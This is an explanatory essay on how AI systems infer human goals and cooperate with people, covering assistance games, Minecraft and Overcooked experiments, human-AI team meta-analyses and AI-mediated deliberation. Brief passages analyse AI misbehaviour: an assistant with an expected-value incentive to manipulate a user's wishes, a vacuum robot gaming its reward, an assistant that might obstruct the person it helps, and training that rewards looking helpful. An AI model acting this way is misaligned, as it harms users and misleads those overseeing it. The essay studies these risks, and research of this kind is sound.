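Each of these explanations can be written as a description of Ana's behaviour plus a few extra lines. No explanation that fits can be much shorter, because it must contain enough information to reproduce her behaviour. The explanation that people would recognise as the right one probably has to be longer, because it must also separate her wishes from her mistakes. In one experiment on anchoring, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A good account of those shoppers would include the size of each effect and also class it as an error, though their purchases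 don't show that it is one.

Choosing the simplest explanation also can't distinguish a goal from its opposite. If we reverse every reward in the right explanation and have the planner reverse them back before it acts, the behaviour is the same and the program is barely longer. This happened when *D* and *b* both changed sign.

Armstrong and Mindermann's argument about reversal is stronger than their argument about length. They only conjecture that the right explanation is longer than the silly ones, mainly because human judgements of rationality vary so much and people have long failed to find a simple theory of them. Program length also depends on the programming language, and someone who already knew the right explanation could design a language in which it is a single character. But the reversal is enough to defeat the appeal to simplicity, because a robot with two opposite and equally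 simple accounts of Ana has no reason to bring her coffee.

### Assuming something about people

People constantly infer what others want, and they often reach the same conclusions. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions that they didn't get from watching behaviour alone. The two researchers call these normative assumptions, because they concern what counts as a sensible choice, and hope that a few of them, plus enough data, will let machines infer what people want.

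In Ana's case, if the robot assumes that *b* is positive, because people choosing drinks rarely aim for the one they like least, it can rule out the third row of the table. If it also knows roughly how reliable people are in such choices, it can tell the first two rows apart.

A machine can estimate some human biases, such as short-sighted planning, while inferring people's goals. Owain Evans and others did this in work that Armstrong and Mindermann cite. It was possible because the researchers had specified in advance what the biases would look like. Dafoe and colleagues likewise note that inference from behaviour often gives useful results only if someone supplies enough prior knowledge or lets the learner control the situations it observes.

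But a machine that wrongly assumes every mistake is a random slip will interpret a repeated mistake as a preference. If Ana forgets her umbrella on most wet days, the machine will infer that she likes getting wet, and it will become more confident each time she forgets.

Shared assumptions also have limits. A 1984 comparison of American and Indian participants found that they explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about the rational choice in a well-known puzzle about gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Common knowledge of psychology is probably enough to infer whether Ana likes coffee, but it isn't enough to infer whether her weekly lottery ticket is a mistake or a cheap pleasure.

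So the theorem rules out learning people's goals with no assumptions about people, which hardly anyone tries to do. An engineer needs assumptions that are accurate enough for the job. Language models may have an advantage here because they learned from text full of remarks about who acted out of spite and who regretted a purchase, though they will also have learned people's disagreements from that text.

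### What choices leave out

Even with a good model of how people choose, a machine can misjudge what a person wants, because choices depend on beliefs as well as goals. If Ana is allergic to nuts and orders a curry she wrongly thinks is nut-free, a robot that learns to order her the same curry will get her a meal she doesn't want.

Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker. Alice has a full house and must call or fold. Bob can beat her only with one unlikely pair of cards, but he has been betting very confidently. She calls. She may want the money and have judged from the odds that she will probably win. Or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he holds those cards. Calling makes sense under either goal, even though one requires her to win the hand and the other requires her to lose it.

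Asking Alice might clear this up, but people can't always answer such questions. Dafoe and colleagues point out that people may not be sufficiently aware of their own preferences, and probably can't completely state their preferences on broad matters. Ana can say which mug she wants, but she would find it much harder to say what kind of city she wants to live in.

In some cases Ana may have no settled answer to report. People describe their own values differently depending on the order of the questions, and the anchoring experiment suggests that some shoppers had no firm price in mind until they had to name one. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that interaction constructs preferences as well as revealing them, and describes preferences as layered across time horizons and levels of abstraction. Late at night Ana may want to watch another episode, to sleep well and to watch less television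 in general. An assistant that controls the screen has to act on one of these wants, but it can learn about only one of them from the button she presses on the remote.

What people want also depends on the setting, and they give instructions with a particular setting in mind. In a textbook example, a robot vacuum cleaner that earns a reward for every bit of dirt it picks up can do best by dumping the dirt and picking it up again. Hadfield-Menell, Abbeel and colleagues propose in *Inverse Reward Design* that a machine should treat even an explicitly programmed reward only as evidence of what its designer wanted. If the designer tested a robot on grass and gravel, her reward is little evidence of what she wants on a kind of terrain she never thought of. The robot should avoid risks there instead of assuming that she doesn't care what happens.

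When people's interests conflict, some will try to mislead the machine about what they want. Dafoe and colleagues note that agents may then have an incentive to misrepresent their preferences, as a seller does when she overstates the lowest price she would accept. An assistant with one user mostly avoids this problem, but one that has to combine several people's preferences faces it because anyone who expects a compromise has a reason to exaggerate.

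### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) changed the problem by making the person an active participant. It pointed out two problems with the older method. First, a robot that adopted the goals it observed would try to get coffee for itself, when its goal should be for Ana to have coffee. Second, the method assumed that Ana acts as if nobody were watching, but making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone to make it. A good teacher explains the steps and shows where the spare beans are, and a good pupil asks what an unfamiliar button does.

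Their model, now usually called an assistance game, has two players, a person and a robot. Both receive the same payoff,

*R*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; *θ*),

where *s* is the state of the world, *a*ᴴ and *a*ᴿ are the person's and the robot's actions, and *θ* describes what the person wants. Only the person knows *θ*. The robot starts with a probability for each possible *θ* and updates these as it watches. In the terms of the earlier games, this is pure common interest, and all the difficulty lies in the missing information. Nobody has to program the person to teach or the robot to learn, because both gain if the robot finds out what *θ* is.

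An example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues shows why a person might deliberately act against her immediate interest. Ana wants paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth *θ* to her and a staple is worth 1 − *θ*, where *θ* is between 0 and 1. She first makes two items, in any combination. Then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

Suppose *θ* is 0.49, so that Ana likes staples slightly better. If she thought only of her own turn, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would infer that she prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she gets only 1.00 on her turn, but the robot can infer that she values the two about equally, and it makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

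For any *θ*, making one of each brings Ana a total of 1 + 50 = 51, while making two staples brings her 92(1 − *θ*). One of each is therefore her best choice when *θ* is between 41/92 (about 0.45) and, by symmetry, 51/92 (about 0.55). A robot that expected Ana to act as if she were alone would conclude from that choice that *θ* was exactly one half.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a robot learning which parts of a map its user valued, using 500 randomly chosen sets of values. The robot learned much more from demonstrations designed to teach than from expert ones. The expert went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little except where that spot was. The teacher also visited another good area.

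They then varied how reliable the robot expected its teacher to be (*b* in the choice formula). The robot did best with a middling value. A robot that expects random choices learns nothing from them, while one that expects perfect choices can't tell a strong preference from a weak one, because both would lead to the same choice every time.

An assistance game also gives the machine a reason to ask questions. Suppose an assistant is 90% sure which of two files Ana wants deleted. If a right guess is worth 1 and a wrong one −1, acting on its best guess is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 on average. Asking first is worth 1 minus the burden of interrupting her, so the assistant should ask if that burden is below 0.2. If a wrong guess would destroy her only copy of some photographs, worth −20, then guessing is worth 0.9 − 2 = −1.1 on average, and the assistant should ask unless the burden is more than 2.1.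 This assumes that Ana knows the answer and gives it honestly.

The theory describes the best that the pair could do if they agreed on their strategies beforehand, but in practice programmers can choose only the robot's strategy, not Ana's. "One of each" means "about equal" only to a robot that reads it that way, just as a colour hint in Hanabi means "play this card" only to a partner who follows the same convention. The robot therefore still needs a model of how people behave, which brings back Armstrong and Mindermann's problem.

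Assistance games are also computationally hard to solve. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that they are easier than cooperative games in general because the person's goal is the only hidden information, so one can treat the game as a problem for a single decision-maker who can't see everything that matters. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reduced the remaining computation by an exponential factor and removed the need to assume that the person is rational. However, according to *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), designing learning algorithms that provably play these games optimally was still an open problem. The paper proposes several algorithms, including some for a special class in which the game consists of communication.

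### Building houses in Minecraft

Until recently, researchers had tried assistance games only on toy problems with about ten possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) tested them in the building game Minecraft, where an assistant that can't see the plan helps a person build a house. The building space measures 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The pair gains a point for each block correctly placed or removed and loses one for each mistake.

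An assistant trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, learned to do very little because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong. With the basic version of PPO, it built none of the house on average, and with the most carefully adjusted version, it built 7%. One of the adjustments rewarded the assistant only for blocks it placed itself. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because such an assistant might gain by keeping the person from building.

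Their own program, AssistanceZero, extends AlphaZero, which mastered chess and Go by searching through possible future moves. This search requires knowing each move's reward and what will happen next. In an assistance game, both depend on the person's hidden goal. AssistanceZero therefore learns to predict which block belongs in each place and what the person will do next, and it uses these predictions in its search. With the same simulated person, it built 27% of the house.

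Laidlaw and colleagues compared several simulated people because the choice mattered a great deal. Two were trained simply to build the house and were close to the rational agent of the older theory. Others imitated recordings of five real players. The most useful ones combined imitation with planning, much as Diplodocus did in Diplomacy.

| Simulated person | Error in predicting real players' actions | Share of house finished alone in 10 minutes |
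|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking (PPO) | 12.23 | 99% |
| Reward-seeking (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation with planning | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real players | – | 80% |

The reward-seeking models built far too fast and predicted real players badly, and the assistants that trained with them did worst. This is some of the best evidence that a machine can replace the assumption of rationality with something better. The replacement came from only 18 recorded sessions. It worked because the researchers knew what the players were trying to build and could see how people pursue a known goal, but nobody has that information outside a game.

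Laidlaw and colleagues then compared AssistanceZero with two assistants that they had trained roughly as companies train language models. One learned to predict a builder's actions, as an autocomplete tool does. The other had further training to imitate an expert human assistant, a step known as supervised fine-tuning. In simulation, the results were:

| Assistant | Person's building actions | Share of house built by the assistant |
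|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Prediction only | 240 | 2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 241 | 3% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% |

Sixteen people also tried the assistants. Each built the same house once for practice and then four more times in different conditions. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the fine-tuned assistant and 4.0 for an expert human. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They particularly liked how it responded to corrections. If it built the walls too high and the player broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

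The gap between the two machines probably overstates the advantage of assistance games. The fine-tuned assistant learned from about nine sessions with a human expert, while companies fine-tune language models on far more data. Laidlaw and colleagues also didn't test reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's replies shape its training, because it was hard to apply to single moves in Minecraft. And the players knew exactly what they wanted, because they had a finished plan that they could display as a see-through blueprint. Their goal never changed, so the experiment avoids most of the obstacles that arise when people are unsure what they want.

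### When a chat assistant should ask

Laidlaw and colleagues argue that the usual way of training chat assistants discourages them from asking clarifying questions. Raters judge one reply at a time, but a clarifying question helps only in later turns, so a confident guess may score better. Raters can also mistake an unhelpful reply for a helpful one, which rewards the model for looking helpful.

Laidlaw and colleagues sketch an alternative in which messages count as moves in an assistance game. One language model would play a person with a hidden task, the assistant would talk with it over many turns, and another model would then judge whether the assistant had completed the task. For programming, the hidden task could be to write code that passes a set of tests. The assistant would then have a reason to ask about unclear requirements and to fix bugs that the user hadn't noticed. But the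 simulated person would again have to resemble real people, and the researchers haven't yet built such a system.

It is harder to say how much of a problem guessing is in practice. In the research proposal *Scaling a Rational Approach to Cooperative Intelligence*, Tan states that current assistants often misunderstand what users want, especially when instructions are ambiguous or tasks are long. Tan gives no error rate and makes the claim while seeking funding for a rival approach. Developers have also had good commercial reasons to fix this weakness.

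Tan's rival approach keeps an explicit probability for each goal a user might have. The machine treats the user's actions and instructions as evidence, and takes the remaining uncertainty into account when it plans. Computing these probabilities used to be too slow for live use. Tan reports that one of her methods runs 100 to 1,000 times faster than earlier ones, but this doesn't show that it can handle the range of requests people bring to a chat assistant.

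A good test of these systems would vary how ambiguous the request is and how much harm a wrong guess would do. An assistant that always asked would rarely mistake anyone's intent, but few people would want to use it. The calculation with Ana's files suggests that a good assistant would guess about a font and ask about a deletion, even if it were equally unsure about both.

### Are preferences the right target?

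*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), which Tan co-wrote, questions whether a machine should aim at preferences at all. AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their principals intend, often rests on the view that a system should satisfy the preferences of the person it serves as fully as possible, or the combined preferences if it serves many people. The paper rejects treating preferences as basic, whether in describing people, in deciding what a machine should learn or in setting a standard for what it should do.

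The smoker's craving and her resolution to stop may both be real, and she may have reasons for one that she doesn't have for the other. The paper argues against the view that smoking has some true value of *D* that the machine must find, because reducing the craving and the resolution to a single number requires a judgment about how much each should count. *Constructive Alignment* similarly says that it is unclear which layer of a person's preferences should have authority.

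Defenders of assistance games can reply, in part, that *θ* doesn't have to be a list of likes and dislikes. Laidlaw and colleagues allow it to be any information that describes the shared goal, such as a set of tests for a program, and in principle it could include promises or social norms. But the 2016 definition makes *θ* fixed, so it doesn't fit someone who changes her mind about smoking.

Changes in what people want matter even more because the machine can cause them. An advertisement may persuade people to buy something, and a naive learner will then conclude that they wanted it all along. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a machine may even have an incentive to change people's wishes deliberately. Suppose an assistant can either leave Ana's wishes alone and provide her with 10 units of value, or talk her into wanting something very easy to supply. It assigns a 5% probability to the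 new wish counting as what she really wants, in which case satisfying it is worth 100 units. Otherwise she keeps 9 of her original 10 units. Persuading her has an expected value of 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 9 = 13.55, which is more than 10, so the assistant persuades her even though it assigns a 95% probability to making her worse off.

*Constructive Alignment* concludes that a system can't be judged only by whether it satisfies the preferences people express, because it might pass that test by shaping what they come to want. Tan's proposal suggests judging it instead by principles that the people affected could reasonably agree on. Those principles could forbid the assistant from manipulating Ana, no matter how pleased she would be afterwards. But the machine would still have to infer what people could reasonably agree on, and they disagree about that too.

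For many tasks the older target is good enough. A player who can see the blueprint of her house wants that house, and an assistant serves her well by helping her build it. The objection is stronger for an assistant that someone consults every day for years, because by then its advice will have influenced many of the wishes it is trying to infer.

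## How well do people and AI systems work together in practice?

An AI system can know what a person wants and still work badly with them. In the video game Overcooked, two cooks share a kitchen, a goal and a score, so neither has to guess what the other wants. But an agent that plays very well with a copy of itself can be a poor partner for a person.

### Two cooks in one kitchen

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built a simplified version of the game for *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, let the soup cook, pour it into a dish and serve it, and each serving earns them both 20 points. They work faster if they split the jobs, but they can block each other's path.

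Agents trained through self-play scored very well with copies of themselves, but their scores fell sharply when Carroll and colleagues paired them with a program that imitated people's play. The same happened to agents trained in a group with other learning agents.

The same kind of training had produced agents that beat experts at Go, but an opponent's mistakes help an agent, while a partner's mistakes can hurt both players. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, an agent in a zero-sum game picks the move that guarantees it 3 points, and its opponent's mistake raises this to 7. In a game with a shared score, the agent picks the move that leads to 8 points if its partner replies well. The partner makes a mistake, and both get 1, the worst result in the game.

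The agents had also developed rigid habits. In a kitchen with two pots, they used only the top one, so an agent would wait for soup from that pot while the person filled the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they usually relied on both cooks going the same way round for each part of the job. People had no fixed direction, and the agents kept bumping into them until the people gave way.

Carroll and colleagues then recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens, trained a model to imitate those players, and had a new agent practise with the model. Sixty people recruited online each played with one type of agent. The agent that had practised with the human model beat the others in three kitchens and roughly matched the best of them in the other two. Its advantage was smaller than in simulation, probably because real people learned as they played and the imitation model couldn't.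 After a few collisions, people worked out which way an agent would go and kept out of its path.

### Practice with many partners

The human model might have helped because it behaved like a person, or only because its erratic play prepared the agent for more situations. Carroll and colleagues thought the second explanation unlikely. Two years later, *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) showed that training with varied partners can help an agent a lot, even without data from human games.

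Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, began by training 32 self-play agents separately, so that the agents would develop different habits. They saved a copy of each agent before training, another when it reached half its final score, and another at the end. This gave them 96 partners, ranging from untrained to expert. They then trained a new agent to play as well as possible with all of them. The partners had stopped learning, so only the new agent could adapt.

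Including weaker partners made a large difference. The table shows the average number of soups that the new agent and an unfamiliar partner delivered:

| Unfamiliar partner | Practice with partners of all three skill levels | Practice with fully trained partners only |
|---|---|---|
| Program that imitates people | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Varied self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

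Strouse and colleagues then had 114 people each play 20 one-minute rounds with a mix of agents. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered the most soup, and people preferred that agent as a partner. It even outperformed an agent that had trained with a model of human play, but this was a weak test because the model had learned from only half of the data from five recorded games per kitchen.

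People preferred the agent that had practised with a human model to one that had practised in a group of learning agents, although the two agents' teams didn't differ significantly in how much soup they delivered.

However, the 96 practice partners varied in skill but all had the same goal, so training with them did not prepare a Fictitious Co-Play agent for someone with different preferences. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person who would rather cook tomatoes than onions. The agent ignores what she is doing and adds onions to her tomatoes, and the resulting soup earns nothing.

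Later methods were designed more deliberately for variety. CoMeDi, for example, trains a set of partners whose habits work badly with each other's. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) compared it with three other agents in games with 25 people. In the ring-shaped kitchen, only CoMeDi scored higher with people than an expert human partner did, and the difference was barely statistically significant. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) combines simulated and human play to generate practice partners.

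### When a team does worse than its better member

In many jobs, a person or an AI system could do the work alone, so a team is worth having only if it does better than either would alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together.

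On average, people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two alone (Hedges' *g* = −0.23), but better than the person alone (*g* = 0.64). Hedges' *g* is the difference between two averages in standard deviations, which measure how much individual scores vary. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of −0.23 means a drop of 2.3 points. The AI therefore usually helped people, but on average it would have been better still to leave the task to whichever of the two was better at it.

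The result depended heavily on the task and on who was better at it:

| Comparisons included | Combination against the better of the two alone |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Decisions between fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as a text or an image | +0.19 |
| Person better than the AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than the person | −0.54 |

The gain for creative tasks comes from only 34 comparisons and could be due to chance, but the difference between creative tasks and decisions is statistically reliable. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work includes routine parts that an AI can take over while the person supplies the ideas. In most decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person made the final choice. About 85% of the comparisons in their preprint, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, involved decisions, so the overall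 average mostly describes that arrangement.

Giving people the final decision can help or hurt accuracy, as shown in an experiment by Cabrera and others that Vaccaro and colleagues cite. The AI was right 73% of the time, both when spotting fake hotel reviews and when identifying birds. People alone were right about 55% of the reviews, and the AI's advice raised that to 69%, still worse than the AI alone. With birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, and the AI's advice raised that to 90%, better than either people or the AI alone.

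Suppose the people and the AI made their mistakes about hotel reviews independently, and people kept any answer on which both agreed. The two would then have disagreed on 48% of the reviews, and the AI would have been right in about seven out of ten of those. Overall accuracy of 69% would mean that people chose the right answer in only about six out of ten disagreements. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI.

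Many experiments compare the human-AI team only with the person working alone. In *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Steyvers and Kumar (2024) point out that this test is easy to pass when the AI is more accurate than the person, because the person can always take the AI's advice.

### Does stronger AI change the result?

The 2024 analysis covered mostly older systems that sort or predict. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, with AI agents finding the papers, reading them and extracting the numbers. The two sets of studies hardly overlap, but the results are similar:

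| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Comparisons behind the second row | 370 | 171 |

The finding has held up since generative AI arrived. These figures don't show that collaboration has become worse, because their margins of error overlap. When Vaccaro and colleagues left out unusual experiments, the shortfall shrank from 0.35 to 0.20. The researchers also checked only small samples of the agents' work by hand.

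It is less clear whether the finding holds for the strongest models of 2026. The paper gives no separate results for newer models, and it includes only peer-reviewed experiments, which are often published long after the models they tested came out. But the 2024 results give some reason to expect the shortfall to last. Combinations of a person and an AI did worst where the AI was better than the person, and stronger models will be better than people at more tasks. A person who makes the final decision but can't tell when the AI is wrong can do no better than accept its answers.

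People don't always do better with AI than without it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites an experiment in which consultants using AI completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster when the tasks were within the AI's abilities. On a task just beyond those abilities, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to answer correctly than those without it.

Some of the shortfall may come from how researchers run these experiments. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. The typical study gave people about 30 trials in a single session, with no practice and no feedback on whether their answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included such feedback in any condition.

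Feedback seemed to matter most when the AI explained its advice. With both explanations and feedback, people and AI together beat the better of the two working alone by 0.30, but with explanations and no feedback, they fell short by 0.31. This could explain why the original analysis found no overall benefit from explanations. A person may find a wrong explanation convincing until she learns the right answer. However, the margin of error for the 0.30 gain includes zero. Also, none of the experiments deliberately varied feedback, so some other feature of those studies may have caused the difference.

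Dividing the work is another possible remedy. *AutoAnalysis* found that combinations of a person and an AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. The 2024 analysis found no reliable effect, but only three of its experiments assigned the parts in advance. The newer result is also tentative, because *AutoAnalysis* tested many features without correcting for the number of tests.

### Repeated games and cheap talk

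In all these experiments, the person and the AI were on the same side. Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018), in *Cooperating with machines*, studied repeated games in which the person's and the AI's interests partly conflict. They began by comparing 25 algorithms across a wide range of two-player games. A more forgiving version of tit-for-tat did well in the Prisoner's Dilemma but not consistently in other games. Regret-minimising algorithms like those used in poker did poorly.

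The best all-round algorithm, S++, chooses from a set of strategies, some fair and some bullying. It sets a target for its earnings per round, picks a strategy that could meet it, follows that strategy for a few rounds and then adjusts the target based on the results. S++ learned to cooperate with copies of itself, but with people it reached mutual cooperation in fewer than 30% of rounds. People didn't cooperate consistently with each other either.

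Crandall and colleagues then let players choose messages from a fixed list before each round. They extended S++ into S#, which sends messages describing its current strategy. S# also favours strategies that fit its partner's latest proposal. In the last of three studies, 66 people played Chicken, the Prisoner's Dilemma and a third game. Messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between two people and between a person and S#. Many participants couldn't tell S# from a person.

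These messages were non-binding ("cheap talk"), but over many rounds a partner can check whether a player's moves match its messages, and S# drew both from the same strategy. *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation* notes that without messages, S# often fails to establish cooperation with people, although it does much better with similar machines.

The computer interface hid the partner's identity, so participants may have believed they were dealing with a person. They might have been less willing to cooperate with a partner they knew was a machine.

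### Taking advantage of a cooperative machine

Jurgis Karpus and others tested human cooperation with AI agents in the United States, in experiments published in 2021. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiments in Japan, in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*. About 600 people in each country each played one game, once, for real money, with either another person or an AI agent. The researchers said they were developing the agent to reason much as people do.

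The two games were the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Trust game. In the Trust game, the first player can either end the game, which gives both players 30 points, or let the second player decide. The second player then chooses between 70 points each and 100 for herself with nothing for the first player. If the first player thinks the second will share with probability *p*, trusting her yields 70*p* points on average, which is more than 30 when *p* is above 3/7, or about 43%.

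The second player's choice in the Trust game helps separate exploitation from distrust. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, people may defect because they fear their partner will. In the Trust game, the second player knows that her partner has already cooperated, so if she takes the 100 points, it can't be out of that fear.

American participants expected AI agents to be about as cooperative as people, but they cooperated with the agents less. They felt bad about exploiting a person but not a machine. Karpus and colleagues call this willingness to take advantage of a cooperative machine "algorithm exploitation", and earlier studies had found it in several Western countries. Japanese participants cooperated equally with people and machines and felt much the same about exploiting either, although the researchers had predicted that algorithm exploitation would also appear in Japan, perhaps in a weaker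 form.

A comparison of two countries can't establish the cause. Karpus and colleagues mention the belief, in some Japanese traditions, that objects can have souls. But they also cite a review of 50 studies which suggests that people in Japan view robots less favourably than people in several Western countries do. The Japanese experiments took place in summer 2021, before chat assistants were common, and attitudes may have changed since.

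A self-driving car usually acts for someone, and that person bears the loss when other drivers take advantage of it. If they know that Ana's car always gives way, they can cut in front of it without feeling guilty, and Ana arrives late. Her car may therefore have to be less accommodating than a polite human driver.

### Learning from people who cooperate

Developers might avoid some of these problems by studying how people cooperate. Çelikok, Bandyopadhyay and Loftin (2025), in *Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents*, propose a way for machines to learn from records of such cooperation. They imagine a team leader, Alice, whose AI assistant keeps sending curt messages and allocating work unfairly, despite her corrections. Her colleagues stop telling it about their constraints, and it never asks. An assistant that only imitates past conversations between people may have no example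 to follow, because people might not have stopped telling a human colleague about their constraints.

The proposal assumes that the people in the records are consistent and that any two of them are compatible. A person is consistent if, whoever her partner is, she does nearly as well over time as she would have by always repeating her best single action. Two people are compatible if they soon do about as well together as they would in an equilibrium that no other equilibrium is better than for both players.

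The machine first imitates people for the few rounds it needs to learn what its partner wants. It then commits to a strategy that makes the partner's best reply worth about as much to her as cooperating with another person would be. Because she is consistent, she will come close to that best reply.

Imitating only the opening rounds takes far less data. Çelikok and colleagues' estimate of the number of records needed includes the factor *N*^(2(*t* + 1)), where *N* is the number of possible actions and *t* is the number of rounds to imitate. With two actions, this factor is 256 for three rounds and about 4 million for ten.

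No experiment has yet tested this theory, and it relies on strong assumptions. The records must include each person's preferences, which are hard to infer from behaviour. Consistency also rules out some of the most valuable cooperation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a consistent player almost always defects, because defecting is always her best single action. The theory is better suited to games like the Stag Hunt, where mutual cooperation is an equilibrium.

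The machine's opening also works only if its partner responds to it as she would to another person. The American participants in Karpus and colleagues' experiments treated machines and people differently, and Alice's colleagues did too.

### Measuring the team

The *Nature* commentary recommended that researchers score teams of people and machines as well as contests between them. The video game Overcooked has become one benchmark for such teams. *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (2023), a review of possible test environments, describes several research versions of the game, and *CooT* (2025) had people play with seven different agents in each of three kitchens. But the game covers only a narrow kind of teamwork, in which two players use a few simple actions to raise a shared score.

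For work such as diagnosis, writing or programming, the public website of *AutoAnalysis* comes closer to a continuously updated record, because its agents add new experiments as they appear. But it can only pool what researchers choose to measure. Its main comparison, between people with and without AI, draws on 451 experiments. Only 54 experiments also tested the AI alone, so the rest can't show whether people with AI did better than the AI by itself.

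*Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* offers a framework for evaluating teams by how people and AI complement each other in reasoning, memory and attention. Berger and colleagues ask researchers to report standard measures of performance and to publish the results of every trial, because an average over a whole session can hide whether people were learning when to rely on the AI.

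## Can AI help people cooperate with one another?

In the team experiments, the AI was one of the partners. When AI helps people cooperate with each other, it is a tool or a go-between, like a program that translates for Ana and Ben while they negotiate. The program has no stake in the deal. Its designers have to account for both people's goals, and the natural measure of success is how well Ana and Ben fare together.

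Few researchers measure joint gains directly. Most record something easier to measure, such as whether people endorse a statement, how warmly they feel towards opponents or how fast a group solves a puzzle. Some of these measures are only loosely related to joint gains.

### The Habermas Machine

The political scientist James Fishkin describes a "trilemma" between giving everyone an equal voice, including as many people as possible, and having them think an issue through. An election gives many people an equal voice but involves little discussion. A citizens' assembly, in which a small representative group debates an issue at length, leaves nearly everyone out.

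To see whether AI could make discussion cheaper, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built a mediator from two language models. They named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people who reason together under ideal conditions will reach agreement. Groups of about five people used it to discuss questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16:

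1. Each person privately writes an opinion of 10 to 200 words.
2. One model writes many candidate "group statements" that try to express common ground.
3. The other model predicts, from each person's opinion, how that person would rank the candidates.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and selects the statements to show. The participants rank these themselves, and the same rule picks a winner.
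5. Each person privately criticises the winner. The models use the critiques to produce revised statements, and the group votes again.

One question takes about 15 minutes, and the participants never talk to each other directly. The voting rule prevents near-identical statements from splitting the vote, since otherwise ten versions of a popular compromise could lose to one unpopular statement.

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each group the mediator. The mediators had some training and earned a bonus whenever the group preferred their statement. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time.

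That is a modest lead over amateurs. The machine also wrote longer statements, about 126 words against 105, and people preferred longer statements. They still endorsed the machine's statements more strongly after adjusting for length. A separate panel of 155 judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no reliable difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

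The critiques helped. Participants preferred the revised statement to the original in 64–68% of cases. Another experiment tested whether this preference only reflected the extra effort they had put in. One version of the machine revised its statement without seeing the critiques, and groups ranked its revisions lower than revisions informed by the critiques.

Tessler and colleagues measured a group's agreement on an issue by subtracting the share of members on the smaller side from the share on the larger side. A group split four to one scores 60 points, and a unanimous group scores 100. Scores rose by about 8 points on average after the discussions, and in one set of groups the share with unanimous views rose from 23% to 39%. In a comparison experiment, 372 people only read each other's opinions, and their groups' scores didn't change.

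So mediation seems to have reduced division, but using a machine as the mediator may not have mattered much. In an exploratory analysis, groups converged about as much when the human mediator's statement had won. The machine's clearest advantage is that it takes seconds to write a statement, while a person needs several minutes.

A mediator could also reduce division by gradually pressuring the minority to give in. Majorities grew in 29–32% of rounds and minorities in 20–26%, but an analysis of the texts suggests that the statements didn't cause this difference. Minorities made up 29% of the groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones.

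Tessler and colleagues then ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people representative of the UK population. Over three weekly sessions, the share who wanted fewer people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and the share who wanted to make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit didn't change. The assembly left out the expert testimony that such events usually include, and the machine doesn't check facts, so a group could agree on a mistaken view. Participants also didn't have to act on what they agreed.

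### Objections to machine mediation

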